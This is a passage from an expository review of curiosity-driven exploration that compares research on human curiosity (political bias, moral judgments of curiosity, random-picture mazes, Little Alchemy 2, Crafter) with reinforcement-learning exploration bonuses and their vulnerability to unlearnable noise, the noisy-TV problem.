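Political groups can give their members a different reason not to look into something. Dan Kahan, a professor of law and psychology at Yale, argues that positions on climate change or gun control have become badges of membership. One person's opinion has no effect on the climate, but that person may lose friends by holding an opinion the group rejects. Kahan therefore thinks it is rational for individuals to process evidence in a way that keeps their beliefs in line with their group's.

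On this view, knowing more science need not bring opponents closer. In surveys that Kahan describes for the Cultural Cognition Project, a research group at Yale, liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans who understood more science disagreed more about climate change, fracking and guns. Science curiosity did not follow this pattern. Kahan defines it as a general disposition to seek out scientific information for pleasure, which makes it an interest in the sense used here. As science curiosity increased, the views of both sides moved in the same direction, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Curiosity About Science Helps to Offset Political Biases* reports that the gap between them also narrowed, a result Kahan had not expected.

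An experiment suggests a reason. Participants saw two headlines about climate change, one supporting each side, and chose the one they found more interesting. In one pair, the first headline reported the surprising finding that Arctic ice was melting faster than expected, and the second reported "still more evidence" that warming had slowed. In the other pair, the surprising finding favoured the sceptics. People with little curiosity about science tended to choose the story that suited their politics. According to the Cultural Cognition Project, moderately curious people were 32 percentage points (±19) more likely than incurious people to choose the story that went against their politics.

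Scientific American's *Why Smart People Are Vulnerable to Putting Tribe Before Truth* reports a sample of 750 people. According to PBS's *Scientific curiosity could bridge partisan divide, new study says*, moderately curious liberal Democrats had only a 44 percent chance of choosing the sceptical story. They were less one-sided than other liberals, but did not generally prefer the other side's evidence. The reported comparison was between surprising but unwelcome news and familiar but welcome news, so it may show a taste for surprise more than openness to opponents. PBS also notes that the results don't indicate whether anyone's views changed.

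Kahan argued that knowledgeable partisans disagree more because people who reason well use that ability to defend their group's position. The best-known support for this was an experiment in which people good with numbers misread a table when the correct answer was politically unwelcome. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) repeated the experiment with 2,355 Americans and five political topics in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. People who were better with numbers read the table more accurately whichever side it favoured. On average, participants did 9.3 percentage points better when the correct answer suited their politics. This does not overturn the survey finding that knowledgeable partisans disagree more, but it makes Kahan's explanation less convincing.

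Many partisans avoid the other side's views. In a 2017 study by Jeremy Frimer, Linda Skitka and Matt Motyl, most people on both sides of the debate over same-sex marriage gave up a chance to win extra money to avoid hearing from their opponents. *A four-level model of political polarization over science* describes a continuing dispute over whether conservatives avoid unwelcome information more than liberals do. Some studies found that they did, but critics questioned their measures and designs, and a meta-analysis of more stringent studies found the two sides equally biased.

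Such avoidance can protect a belief or spare a person irritation, so it need not be about belonging. Kahan's experiment also provides little evidence about ostracism, since participants had no reason to think that friends would find out which headline they had picked.

### What curiosity tells other people

Some religious groups seem likely to disapprove of questions. In earlier research, Gill and Lombrozo found that people take seeking information as a sign of commitment to science, and not seeking it as a sign of commitment to religion. Asking whether God hears prayers might therefore look like a lack of faith.

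White, Mosley and Solomon (2024), in *Adults Show Positive Moral Evaluations of Curiosity About Religion*, found the opposite among Americans. In their first experiment, 321 Christians and Jews judged fictional people who were curious about a religious question, uninterested in it, or already informed about it. Participants of every denomination rated the curious people as morally better than the other two groups. On a six-point scale, Christians rated curious people more than a point higher than uninterested people, and Jews rated them about half a point higher.

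Curious people seem to be judged more moral partly because they make an effort. In another experiment, a character who questioned a religious leader at length and read several books was judged more moral than one who settled for a short magazine article. The second character was rated about as moral as someone who had learned the answer without looking for it.

The approval depended on the subject. In the last experiment, 613 Christians and atheists compared curious people with uninterested ones, with the following differences in moral ratings:

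| Curious about | Christians | Atheists |
|---|---|---|
| Religious practice | +1.66 | −0.22 |
| Hobbies | +0.87 | +0.59 |
| How to cheat or lie | about −2.5 | −2.34 |

Only the atheists thought slightly less of people for being curious about religion, and even they saw those people as warmer than people who lacked that curiosity. Everyone thought less of people for being curious about cheating. Observers seem to judge curiosity by its subject, and to approve of it when they value the knowledge.

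But the religious questions were safe, and most of the curious characters took them to people who taught religion. White and colleagues suggest that believers may be less pleased by somebody who asks why God lets bad things happen to good people or takes an interest in a hostile religion. Results may also differ in countries where people put less value on finding things out for themselves.

The participants were also judging others, so the ratings do not show how expected disapproval affects someone who has a question. That person might lose interest, or might stay just as curious and look up the answer alone. Counting only the questions people ask in company would not distinguish these two cases. A better test would compare what people ask in front of their group with what they look up in private.

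## Experiments with agents that face unlearnable noise

Agents with exploration bonuses have often returned repeatedly to something they cannot learn, whereas stereotypes and group loyalties can keep people away from subjects they could learn. Since 2017, researchers have changed the bonus in several ways to stop it rewarding noise. Each change helped with one kind of noise, but in later experiments another kind usually still attracted the agent.

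### Predicting only what the agent affects

An agent that predicts every pixel of its next camera image makes large errors wherever leaves move in the wind, even though the leaves don't affect the agent. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) had the agent predict a summary of the image instead. One network turns each image into a list of 288 numbers. A second network predicts which action the agent took from the lists before and after it. The two networks train together, so the list comes to contain whatever reveals the action, such as a wall looking larger after a step forward. The leaves reveal nothing about the action, so the list can leave them out. A third network predicts the next list, and its prediction error is used as the agent's exploration bonus.

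The researchers tested this in a nine-room maze from the video game *Doom*, where the only reward was for finding a vest 270 steps away. They replaced 40 percent of the agent's view with white noise. The agent that used these lists, called inverse-dynamics features, still achieved a perfect score. An agent that predicted pixels struggled, although it had managed the same task without the noise. Each method had only three runs, but the difference was large.

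The noise in this test didn't depend on what the agent did, and the method handles that kind of noise best. The features may also leave out things that matter but that the agent can't immediately affect, such as a gate that opens on a timer.

### A television with a remote control

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) let the agent make the noise itself by putting a television in another nine-room maze and giving the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Without the television, agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while agents that also had a prediction-error bonus usually learned to reach it every time. The television slowed learning drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training.

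Inverse-dynamics features did not prevent this. Pressing the remote changes the picture, so a change in the picture reveals the action, and the features have to include enough of the picture to show that change. But the agent can't predict which picture will come next, so its prediction error stays high.

Burda and colleagues built the television because they had not noticed the problem in their experiments on ordinary games. The problem soon appeared in an ordinary game that had no added television.

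### Copying a random network

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes a bonus that no longer depends on predicting the future. A network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers. A second network learns to produce the same list from the same observation, and its error is the bonus. Each observation has only one correct list, so chance cannot make the list unpredictable. The error is small for observations like those the agent has often seen, so the bonus rewards novelty more than surprise.

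*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* compared its method with a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation. One test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one, a setting designed to stop agents from memorizing a sequence of moves. The agent that predicted the next observation ended up going back and forth between two rooms. At the boundary, it could not predict whether one more step would take it across, so it kept earning a bonus there. It averaged 400 points, compared with 8,152 for random network distillation.

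Static remains a problem for this method, as for other novelty bonuses. The bonus falls only as the second network learns to copy the random one on static in general. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that how fast the bonus shrinks with repeated visits is not well defined, since it depends on how the network happens to learn.

In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), the agent carried a television through a three-dimensional maze and could watch it at any time. Random network distillation gave its largest bonuses for watching television, and the agent did no better than one without a bonus. Adding a memory raised the score to 0.9, compared with 0.85 for the agent without a bonus, but watching television still earned the largest bonuses.

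Noise did less harm in a more recent test. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), one room of a four-room maze added a random number to the agent's observation. An agent with a random network distillation bonus spent about two to four times as long in that room as an agent that learned to reach a specified goal. The noise lowered its success rate by only about 11 percent, compared with 8 percent for the other agent. The agent with the bonus also visited 91 percent of the possible states, compared with 36 percent for the other agent. That difference may not reflect better exploration, because the count treated different random numbers in the noisy room as different states, so an agent could raise its coverage by staying there.

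### Asking several models

In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) trained five prediction models on different random samples of the agent's experience and gave the agent a bonus equal to the variance of their predictions. The predictions differ for an unexplored corridor because none of the models has learned what is there, but they converge for noise with training because each model learns to predict the noise's average.

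Suppose the models predict a fair coin, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. After n tosses, each model's forecast is close to 0.5, and the variance between models is about 0.25/n, which is 0.01 after 25 tosses and 0.0001 after 2,500. The squared error of the forecast stays at about 0.25 regardless of n.

In the maze with the switchable television, the agent with this bonus did better than one with a prediction-error bonus, and without the television it did about as well. The researchers also used disagreement to train a robot arm. Because the bonus depends only on the models' predictions, the researchers could adjust the policy directly to increase it, without waiting to see what each action did. After 700 interactions, the arm touched unfamiliar objects in about 67 percent of its test actions, compared with 17 percent for random actions and 1 percent for an agent with a prediction-error bonus.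 The disagreement and prediction-error agents differed in training method as well as bonus, so this comparison does not show how much disagreement contributed.

The agent is still drawn to noise until the models have trained on enough of it to agree. The models may agree too early if they all make the same wrong prediction about a place not in their training data. Using several models also requires more parameters. *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists 26.47 million for a set of these models, about ten times the 2.65 million for a single one. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) reduced this overhead with small models that predict a compressed version of the next observation.

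### Subtracting the expected noise

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, used one model with two outputs, a prediction and an estimate of how much noise to expect around it. The bonus is

r = squared error − η·predicted variance

where η sets how much of the expected noise to subtract. For the fair coin, a trained model predicts 0.5 with a variance of 0.25, so with η = 1 the bonus is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. But if the model still expects a variance of only 0.05, the bonus is 0.20. The coin therefore attracts the agent until the model has learned how noisy it is.

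The researchers first tested the bonus on pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same image, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. An ordinary prediction-error bonus stayed much higher for the random pairs, while the new bonus became equal for both. They then added a television, which the agent could trigger, to grid mazes with four or six rooms. An agent with an ordinary prediction-error bonus explored little of the mazes, but one whose bonus subtracted the expected noise explored much more.

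The subtraction removes only the error caused by noise. If the network is too simple to learn something predictable, the error remains and so does the bonus. The network can also treat error it could reduce by learning as noise, and then it gives no bonus for an unexplored corridor. To reduce this risk, Mavor-Parker and colleagues included a setting that limits how much noise the network can predict.

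They based the method on a theory that the brain chemical acetylcholine signals how unreliable a prediction is likely to be. They suggest that it signals aleatoric uncertainty in particular. Their agents show that such a signal would be useful, but not that the brain has one, and they propose a virtual-reality experiment with mice to test whether it does.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

These methods all try to exclude noise from a measure of ignorance or novelty. In 2025, Hou and colleagues proposed rewarding improvement instead, citing the monster-game study by Ten and colleagues as their inspiration. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, uses two networks.

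The first network, the dynamics model, predicts the next observation from the current observation and the action. At each step, the agent calculates the logarithm of the model's mean squared error and stores it in a short queue with the observation and action that led to it. The second network, the error model, learns from this queue how large the error tends to be in each situation.

The agent updates both networks at regular intervals. The dynamics model improves with the new data. The error model learns from errors that the dynamics model made before the update, so it estimates how well the old version would have done. The bonus is

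r = expected log error of the old model − log error of the new model

Suppose the old model's typical error in a corridor was 0.20 and the new model's error is 0.10. The bonus is ln 0.20 − ln 0.10 ≈ 0.69. If the error for static is about 0.25 both before and after the update, the bonus is about zero. A single frame of static may be easier or harder to predict than usual, which makes the bonus positive or negative, but these differences cancel on average.

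Because of the logarithm, reducing an error from 0.02 to 0.01 also earns a reward of 0.69. An agent can therefore earn as much by halving a small error as by halving a large one.

Hou and colleagues also offer a proof that links the bonus to information gain. It states that

r ≥ information gain / c

where c is a positive constant, and that the bonus is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. They conclude that the bonus is a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the inequality doesn't establish this. If c = 1, one observation could provide 1 unit of information and earn a bonus of 5, while another provides 2 units and earns 3.

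The proof assumes that noise follows a bell curve, is independent from step to step and has the same spread everywhere. A television in one room of an otherwise predictable maze violates the last assumption, so the proof does not cover the problem the method is meant to solve. The proof also measures the new model's error on the data used to fit it, where it can hardly do worse than the old model. An agent in a maze is tested on new observations, and its predictions can get worse even as it gains information, as with the fair coin.

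The program also differs from the proof in how it calculates the old error. In the proof, the expected old error is an average over all the models the agent considered possible, while the error network averages the past errors of one model. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say what happens when the assumptions about noise fail, and they rely on experiments for those cases.

### Mazes and a car on a hill

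On the handwritten digits, the new bonus fell to about zero for both kinds of pair within 150 steps. The bonus from Mavor-Parker and colleagues' method took about 400 steps to do the same, and until then it was higher for the random pairs. A bonus called EDT, which rewards observations that seem far in time from those in the agent's memory, stayed higher for the random pairs throughout.

Hou and colleagues counted how many of 2,176 positions each agent visited in a three-room maze. When one wall showed random pixels, Learning Progress Monitoring reached 1,434 positions, more than any other method. It also did best, with 1,340, when the agent saw a random photograph whenever it stood idle. Without noise, EDT came first with 1,276, while the published averages imply that Learning Progress Monitoring reached about 1,269. Oddly, Learning Progress Monitoring explored more with a noisy wall than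 without one. The noise probably didn't help it, so other differences between runs may have a large effect even on an average of ten.

Another test used a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Hou and colleagues divided its possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many the agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control. Setting it above zero froze the car and showed the agent random numbers. The average results over five runs were:

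| Bonus | Cells visited without noise | Cells visited with noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement between models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Subtracting expected noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| EME, another bonus based on differences between states | 89.2% | 32.5% | 63.6% |
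| Inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Four of the rival methods explored more than Learning Progress Monitoring when there was no noise. A designer who knows that an environment is predictable would do better to use disagreement. Inverse-dynamics features fell from second place to last when noise was added, as expected when the agent itself causes the noise.

With noise, Learning Progress Monitoring beat disagreement by only 6 percentage points. Its result varied by about 15 points either way, so the lead could be due to chance. The drops also overstate how much the noise attracted the agents, because an agent that set the extra control at random would freeze the car about half the time even if it had no preference for the random numbers.

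In three Atari games, each played with and without noise, Learning Progress Monitoring had the highest score in four of the six comparisons. Noise lowered its score by less than 5 percent in two of the games and raised it slightly in the third. EME had the best score on *Space Invaders* without noise but scored zero when noise was added. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, with no added noise, Learning Progress Monitoring made meaningful progress within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed at least 40 million. This is some evidence that an agent can resist noise and still explore enough to find distant rewards.

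Other agents are also hard to predict, but they shouldn't be ignored, because their behaviour may reveal how a task works. In *Wonder Wins Ways*, Pan, Liu and Wang (2025) had each agent infer its peers' intentions and adjust its curiosity accordingly. The method gives these inferences little weight early in training, when they are unreliable. Pan and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on group tasks with sparse rewards.

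### Frontiers that the agent forgets

An exploration bonus can also fail where nothing is random. Suppose an agent starts between two long corridors. It explores part of the left one, then happens to switch to the right one. By the time it has explored that corridor, it may have forgotten how to reach the place where it stopped on the left. It has already used up the bonus for the first part of the left corridor, so there is no bonus near the start to lead it back. *Go-Explore* (2019) calls this detachment.

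*First return, then explore* (2020) points out that letting old bonuses grow back doesn't reliably solve the problem, because the agent can repeat the same pattern forever. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) attributes detachment to a distant bonus combined with forgetting. A larger bonus at the end of the corridor would therefore not be enough if the agent had forgotten the way there.

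*Go-Explore* keeps an archive of interesting places and how to reach them. The agent returns to one of these places without exploring on the way, then explores from there. Exploration usually involves some random actions, which can take the agent off the route. If an agent acts randomly 5 percent of the time, its chance of completing a 100-step route without a random action is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent.

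### Bonuses that fade too soon or last too long

Pathak and colleagues' 2017 agent also played *Super Mario Bros.* with its bonus as the only reward. It got through more than 30 percent of the first level but kept falling into a pit 38 percent of the way through, which took a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. It had no experience of anything beyond the pit, so it had learned nothing that would favor making the jump.

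Additional training can even make an agent worse in this situation. After training on the first level, the agent covered an average distance of 319 on the third. After further training on the third level, it covered only 97. It could not get past an obstacle there, and everything before the obstacle was already familiar. With almost no bonus left to learn from, its policy slowly deteriorated. Pathak and colleagues compare this to boredom, although a bored person would not lose the ability to play.

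A bonus may also be too small to outweigh an immediate reward. The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* has six doors and four keys, and each key works only once. To finish the level, a player has to open two doors near the end. The player must therefore save two keys by leaving two easier doors shut, although opening them earns points immediately. The agent with random network distillation rarely did this. Burda and colleagues concluded that their bonus was good enough for local choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not for plans that extend across a whole level.

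The same agent had a different problem once it had collected all the points it had learned to get. It began jumping back and forth over a moving skull, stepping between laser gates and getting on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that these dangerous situations stayed novel because the agent had rarely survived long enough to see much of them. They also let the bonus continue after a game ended, so that the risk of losing would not deter the agent from trying a dangerous route to a new room. This may also have reduced the penalty for dying while playing with skulls.

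Even a small bonus can distract an agent if it never fades. Suppose leaving a maze gives a reward of 1 and ends the game, while watching television gives a weighted bonus of 0.01 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, watching forever is worth 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. An exit fifty steps away is worth 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, so an agent that maximizes the discounted sum of rewards and bonuses stays in front of the television even if it knows the way out.

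In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) warn that a persistent bonus changes the task the agent is solving and can leave it with the wrong policy. They prove that a class of bonuses based on information gain falls to zero once the agent is certain enough about how its environment works. Designers can also reduce the bonus's weight β during training, but then they have to guess when the agent has explored enough.

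### Whether bonuses help beyond a few games

Much of the early evidence for exploration bonuses came from Atari games that researchers had chosen because their rewards were hard to find. Even among these, the benefit varied greatly. In Burda and colleagues' comparison of six such games, the average scores were:

| Game | Random network distillation | Error in predicting the next observation | No bonus | Average human |
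|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| *Private Eye* | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| *Venture* | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |
| *Gravitar* | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| *Solaris* | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| *Pitfall!* | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

Random network distillation made a large difference in three games and little or none in the others. The older bonus helped only in *Venture*, and in *Montezuma's Revenge* it was much worse than no bonus.

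Scores in *Montezuma's Revenge* also depended on things other than the bonus. Raising the discount factor for game points from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the agent's performance, as did running more copies of the game at once. When Burda and colleagues repeated one of their best settings with ten runs instead of five, the average changed a great deal. They think an early choice, such as whether to go left or right from the first room, can determine much of the final score. A few runs of one such game are therefore not enough to rank bonuses reliably.

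In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues used 48 Atari games to test a different question, how well agents score when curiosity is their only reward. These agents scored more points than random players in about 75 percent of the games with inverse-dynamics features and 70 percent with random features. Beating random play is a low standard, and the games may favour curiosity. In *Breakout*, for example, breaking bricks creates new patterns as well as earning points. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers often arrange their levels so that exploring leads to success. Where exploring did not lead to success, a curious agent could do worse than a random one. In a small test on five games with sparse rewards, adding curiosity to the game's own points improved the score in four.

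More recent comparisons also give mixed results. *Curiosity-Driven Exploration with Information Bottleneck Representations and Matrix-Based Mutual Information* (Meng and Cui, 2026) combines novelty and prediction error, both measured on a compressed version of each observation. On Acrobot, where a two-part arm has to swing itself upwards, the agent explored much more efficiently than agents with inverse-dynamics features or random network distillation. It had no consistent advantage on a version of the car-and-hill task. Meng and Cui think their method helps most when observations are complicated or the environment is hard to model. That is plausible, but results from two small control tasks can't establish whether it holds more widely.

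## People and agents tested on the same tasks

Researchers test agents for the noisy-TV problem by putting a source of noise in a maze. People have seldom taken the same test, but they have long been expected to pass it, since hardly anyone sits and watches static.

*Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021) began with a maze with no noise. Each place in it was a picture with four grey disks below, and clicking a disk always led to the same next picture. The 12 participants had seen all the pictures beforehand but did not know how they were connected. At seven of the pictures, one disk led onward, one did nothing and two led to a trap, where most disks led back into the trap. Someone clicking at random would need about 10,000 clicks to reach the goal. Participants averaged 118 in the first round and fewer than 20 in the next few.

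Participants had no sign of progress until they reached the goal, but novelty could have guided them. Wrong clicks led to the trap so often that its pictures became familiar, while the pictures near the goal stayed rare. A model that seeks novelty explained people's exploration better than models that seek surprise or uncertainty. Surprise seemed instead to affect how fast people learned. After five rounds, the researchers secretly swapped two pictures. The model could explain how quickly people adapted only if surprising moves sped up learning.

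This maze cannot show whether people are prone to the noisy-TV problem, because seeking novelty is a good strategy in it.

### Fifty random pictures

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) added noise to a maze in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*. The maze had 61 pictures: six on the path, two in a trap, three goals, and 50 in a region without reward. Each picture except the goals had three disks. At the fourth picture on the path, one disk led to a random picture among the 50. At each of those 50, two disks led to another random picture in the region, and the third, always in the same position, led back to the path.

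The researchers told participants that the three goals paid 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs and that the experiment would end once they had reached any goal five times. In practice, each person could reach only one goal, because the last disk on the path led to the other two about once in 100 million clicks. How much the reachable goal paid was random. Of the 57 people in the analysis, 21 found the 2-franc goal, 19 the 3-franc goal and 17 the 4-franc goal. After the first round, the 2-franc group had a good reason to look for a better goal, but the 4-franc group had none.

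During the first round, people learned to avoid the trap but not the random region. The share of their clicks in the random region was about 14 percentage points higher in the second half of the round than in the first. In later rounds, the less reward a person's goal gave, the more of their time they spent in the random region (a correlation of about −0.5).

The 2-franc group's searches did not get shorter between the second and fifth rounds. But the data favour no change over some change by only 3.7 to 1, and 21 people are too few to rule out a slow decline.

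Some people in the 4-franc group also kept visiting the random region, although they already had the highest reward. A few of these visits may have been mistakes, because anyone who forgot which disk to click at the fourth picture could easily land there. Most people knew the maze fairly well, though, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole path correctly when the researchers asked them to draw the maze afterwards. The 4-franc group's maps were somewhat less accurate than the 2-franc group's, probably because the 4-franc group had spent less time exploring.

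The analysis may also understate how much the random pictures attracted people. The researchers excluded four people, three of them in the 4-franc group, who took more than three times their group's average number of clicks. They took this as a sign of inattention, but these could have been the people most attracted to the random pictures.

### Which agent behaves most like a person

To find out what drew people to the region, Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted four kinds of reinforcement-learning agent to their clicks. Three sought money plus one intrinsic reward each, for novelty, surprise or information gain. The fourth had no intrinsic reward but started by expecting untried clicks to pay off. The researchers fitted each model to two-thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every participant had been in a test group.

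The novelty model best described most people in all three groups, and information gain came second. The novelty model also came closest to reproducing 43 summary statistics of people's behaviour, such as the share of time they spent in the random region.

These rewards lead to different behaviour because they fade differently. In the region, as on the television channel that shows fifty pictures at random, information gain shrinks with experience, so an agent that seeks it loses interest. An agent that seeks surprise still gets 5.6 bits from every jump, and almost none from a click on a familiar path.

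A picture's novelty in this model is −log₂ of the share of all clicks that have led to it. If 20 of a person's 200 clicks led to the fourth picture on the path and 2 led to a particular random picture, the novelty is 3.3 bits for the fourth picture and 6.6 bits for the random one. Each random picture stays rare because there are so many of them. But the pictures on the path also become relatively rare if a novelty-seeking agent neglects them, which eventually draws it back out of the region of random pictures.

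Before they had the human data, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2023) simulated agents that each sought only one of these rewards. *Novelty drives human exploration even when it is suboptimal* reports that the information-gain agents searched less from round to round, while the novelty agents stayed attracted to the random region, as the 2-franc group later did. These simulations are better evidence than the fit alone because nobody had adjusted the agents to match people.

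The fitted novelty model predicted just over 40 percent of people's clicks in the first round and over 60 percent in the fifth, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. Some of the later accuracy probably comes from the part of the model that describes money-seeking, because by then people knew where a goal was.

Modirshanechi and colleagues describe their model, which has about 30 parameters, as a summary of thousands of clicks that may not match the mental process behind them. The parameters let the balance between money and intrinsic reward differ from group to group, so the model did not have to predict that the 2-franc group would explore most.

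### Why people seemed to avoid noise in other experiments

The result seems to contradict the monster-game study, in which Ten and colleagues concluded that sensitivity to learning progress steers people away from unlearnable activities. But people's choices in the two studies were more alike than the conclusions drawn from them. Neither group in the monster game avoided the random game, and the group preparing for a test preferred it.

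*Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) gives better evidence that adults follow learning progress. Fifty-five adults played an earlier version of the hiding game that the researchers later gave to four-year-olds. People tended to leave a character when they stopped improving, while novelty had no clear effect on when they left. Both progress and novelty influenced which character they chose next. But all three characters had a usual hiding place that people could learn, so the experiment didn't include pure noise.

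The hope of a larger reward could explain much of the difference. People looking for the 4-franc goal did not know where it was, and 150 of the 174 disks in the maze were in the random region. Even someone searching methodically for money would have spent most of their time there. The people preparing for a test in the monster game may similarly have hoped that the random game had a rule.

The hope of earning more money does not explain the whole pattern, though. At the start of the second round, a person in the 2-franc group who found the 4-franc goal could earn up to 8 extra francs over the remaining four rounds. By the fifth round, finding it could earn them only 2 extra francs, and they had already searched several times without finding it. Someone who cared only about money should therefore have searched less and less. The model that expected untried clicks to lead to rewards also fitted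 worse than the novelty model, and the hope of more money cannot explain any deliberate visits by the 4-franc group.

Modirshanechi and colleagues suggest that control over the noise matters. Their participants called up each new picture themselves, which is more like changing channels or scrolling through social media videos than watching static. Agents have the same kind of control over a television with a remote and over the distracting images in *CIG* (2026). This control may well explain why people click through random pictures but do not watch static. It does not explain the contrast with the monster game, where players also called up each new monster themselves.

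This control also differs from empowerment. In the random region, a person can choose only between going back and jumping somewhere random, which gives 1 bit of influence over the next picture. On most of the path, the three disks lead to three different places, which gives log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. A person who sought empowerment one click ahead would have preferred the path.

The number of distinct pictures is a more promising explanation. The random monsters varied in two features, so if each feature had two forms, there were only four different monsters. After 60 turns, a player would have seen each one about 15 times, whereas 60 random jumps in the maze would show each picture about once. A novelty seeker would therefore tire of the monsters much sooner.

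Having many options also makes progress harder to track. A player can remember roughly how well four games are going, but not what each of 174 disks has taught them. It is much easier to notice that a picture is unfamiliar. When Baranes and colleagues offered 64 games, players' estimates of their own improvement barely correlated with the games they chose (r = −0.06). *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* points out that the best strategy for reducing uncertainty is very hard to work out, especially with limited memory.

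Task length matters less for the contrast between the two experiments, because the monster game's 250 free turns were enough for people to notice that they were not improving. But the maze's five rounds are too few to show whether people would still visit the random region after fifty, or to distinguish the model's measure of novelty from a count bonus such as 1/√N. If an agent did nothing but jump among the 50 pictures, the count bonus would approach zero, while the model's novelty would stay near 5.6 bits.

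People are therefore prone to at least one form of the noisy-TV problem. They keep exploring when a click brings up varied, random pictures, especially if they hope to find something better. It is still unclear how much they would explore without that hope. One test would be to tell people that the region contains no goal, and to give some of them 50 pictures and others four.

### Exploring with knowledge of the world

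The pictures in these mazes had no meaningful connection to one another, so people had little to guide them except how familiar each one was. Players of the online game *Little Alchemy 2* can use what they know about the world. They start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time to make new ones, such as lava from fire and earth. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations produce anything.

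In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) analysed the choices of 29,493 players who combined elements and whose only reward was the new elements they made. The researchers measured an element's empowerment by how many other elements it can help create, which is 83 for a human and only one for an alien. Players do not know these numbers, so the researchers trained neural networks on word meanings and some of the game's combinations to estimate what a player might expect.

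The researchers then compared each combination a player tried with a random one the player could have tried. Expected empowerment predicted the choice better than a preference for rarely used elements did (coefficients of 0.38 and 0.22). Players were more likely to keep playing after creating an empowering element, but not after success alone.

Some of this effect comes from players wanting their combinations to work, since a combination that produces nothing cannot be empowering. When Brändle and colleagues compared successful choices only with other successful combinations, and failures only with other failures, the coefficient for empowerment was 0.08. That analysis used the game's true combinations instead of the networks' estimates, so this coefficient is not strictly comparable with the earlier one, but the effect of empowerment alone seems to be small.

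This measure also differs from empowerment, defined as an agent's influence over what it will observe, because it counts future elements. A player who planned ahead only to see as many new elements as possible would make many of the same choices. The game is therefore better evidence that people look ahead than that they want control.

Brändle and colleagues next tested whether players need to understand the elements. They paid 97 people to play a simplified version of the game and 98 to play it with scrambled pictures and meaningless names. Empowerment predicted choices in the normal version (0.30) but not in the scrambled one (−0.05). The preference for rarely used elements was the same in both (0.09). People seem to fall back on simple counts of what they have tried when they cannot foresee where a choice will lead, which may be why novelty did so well in the picture maze.

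### Adults, children and agents in an open world

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared people and agents in *Crafter*, a game similar to *Minecraft*. Players collect wood and stone, build tools, and have to eat, drink and survive attacks. The researchers analysed data from 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12, who played for up to 20 minutes without a score or a stated goal. They also trained agents for a million steps each. Some agents had a bonus for visiting varied states, some for crossing from familiar into novel territory, and some earned extrinsic reward for achievements in the game.

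Adults did better than both kinds of agent with a bonus on every measure of exploration, including how much of the map they covered and how many achievements they unlocked. Agents needed more than 100 times as many steps to reach similar levels. The agents that earned extrinsic reward did about as well as adults on the average number of achievements per game, so the bonuses were probably part of the reason the other agents did worse. But people also started with much more relevant knowledge. Even beginners know what a pickaxe is for, and 54 percent of the adults and 77 percent of the children had played *Minecraft*.

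Lidayan and colleagues then calculated three quantities from each player's record:

| Measure | What raises it | Relation to people's achievements |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Spreading time over many different situations | Positive |
| Information gain | Trying actions that are new in a given situation | No consistent relation |
| Empowerment | Finding situations where different actions have different, predictable effects | Positive |

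The study concludes that entropy and empowerment may be better models for exploration bonuses. Entropy rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily, so the study suggests rewarding variety (entropy) early and control (empowerment) later.

These correlations do not show what people were trying to do. The researchers defined a situation partly by what the player was carrying, so making a pickaxe creates new situations and new things to do in them. Achievements therefore tend to raise entropy and empowerment whatever the player's motive.

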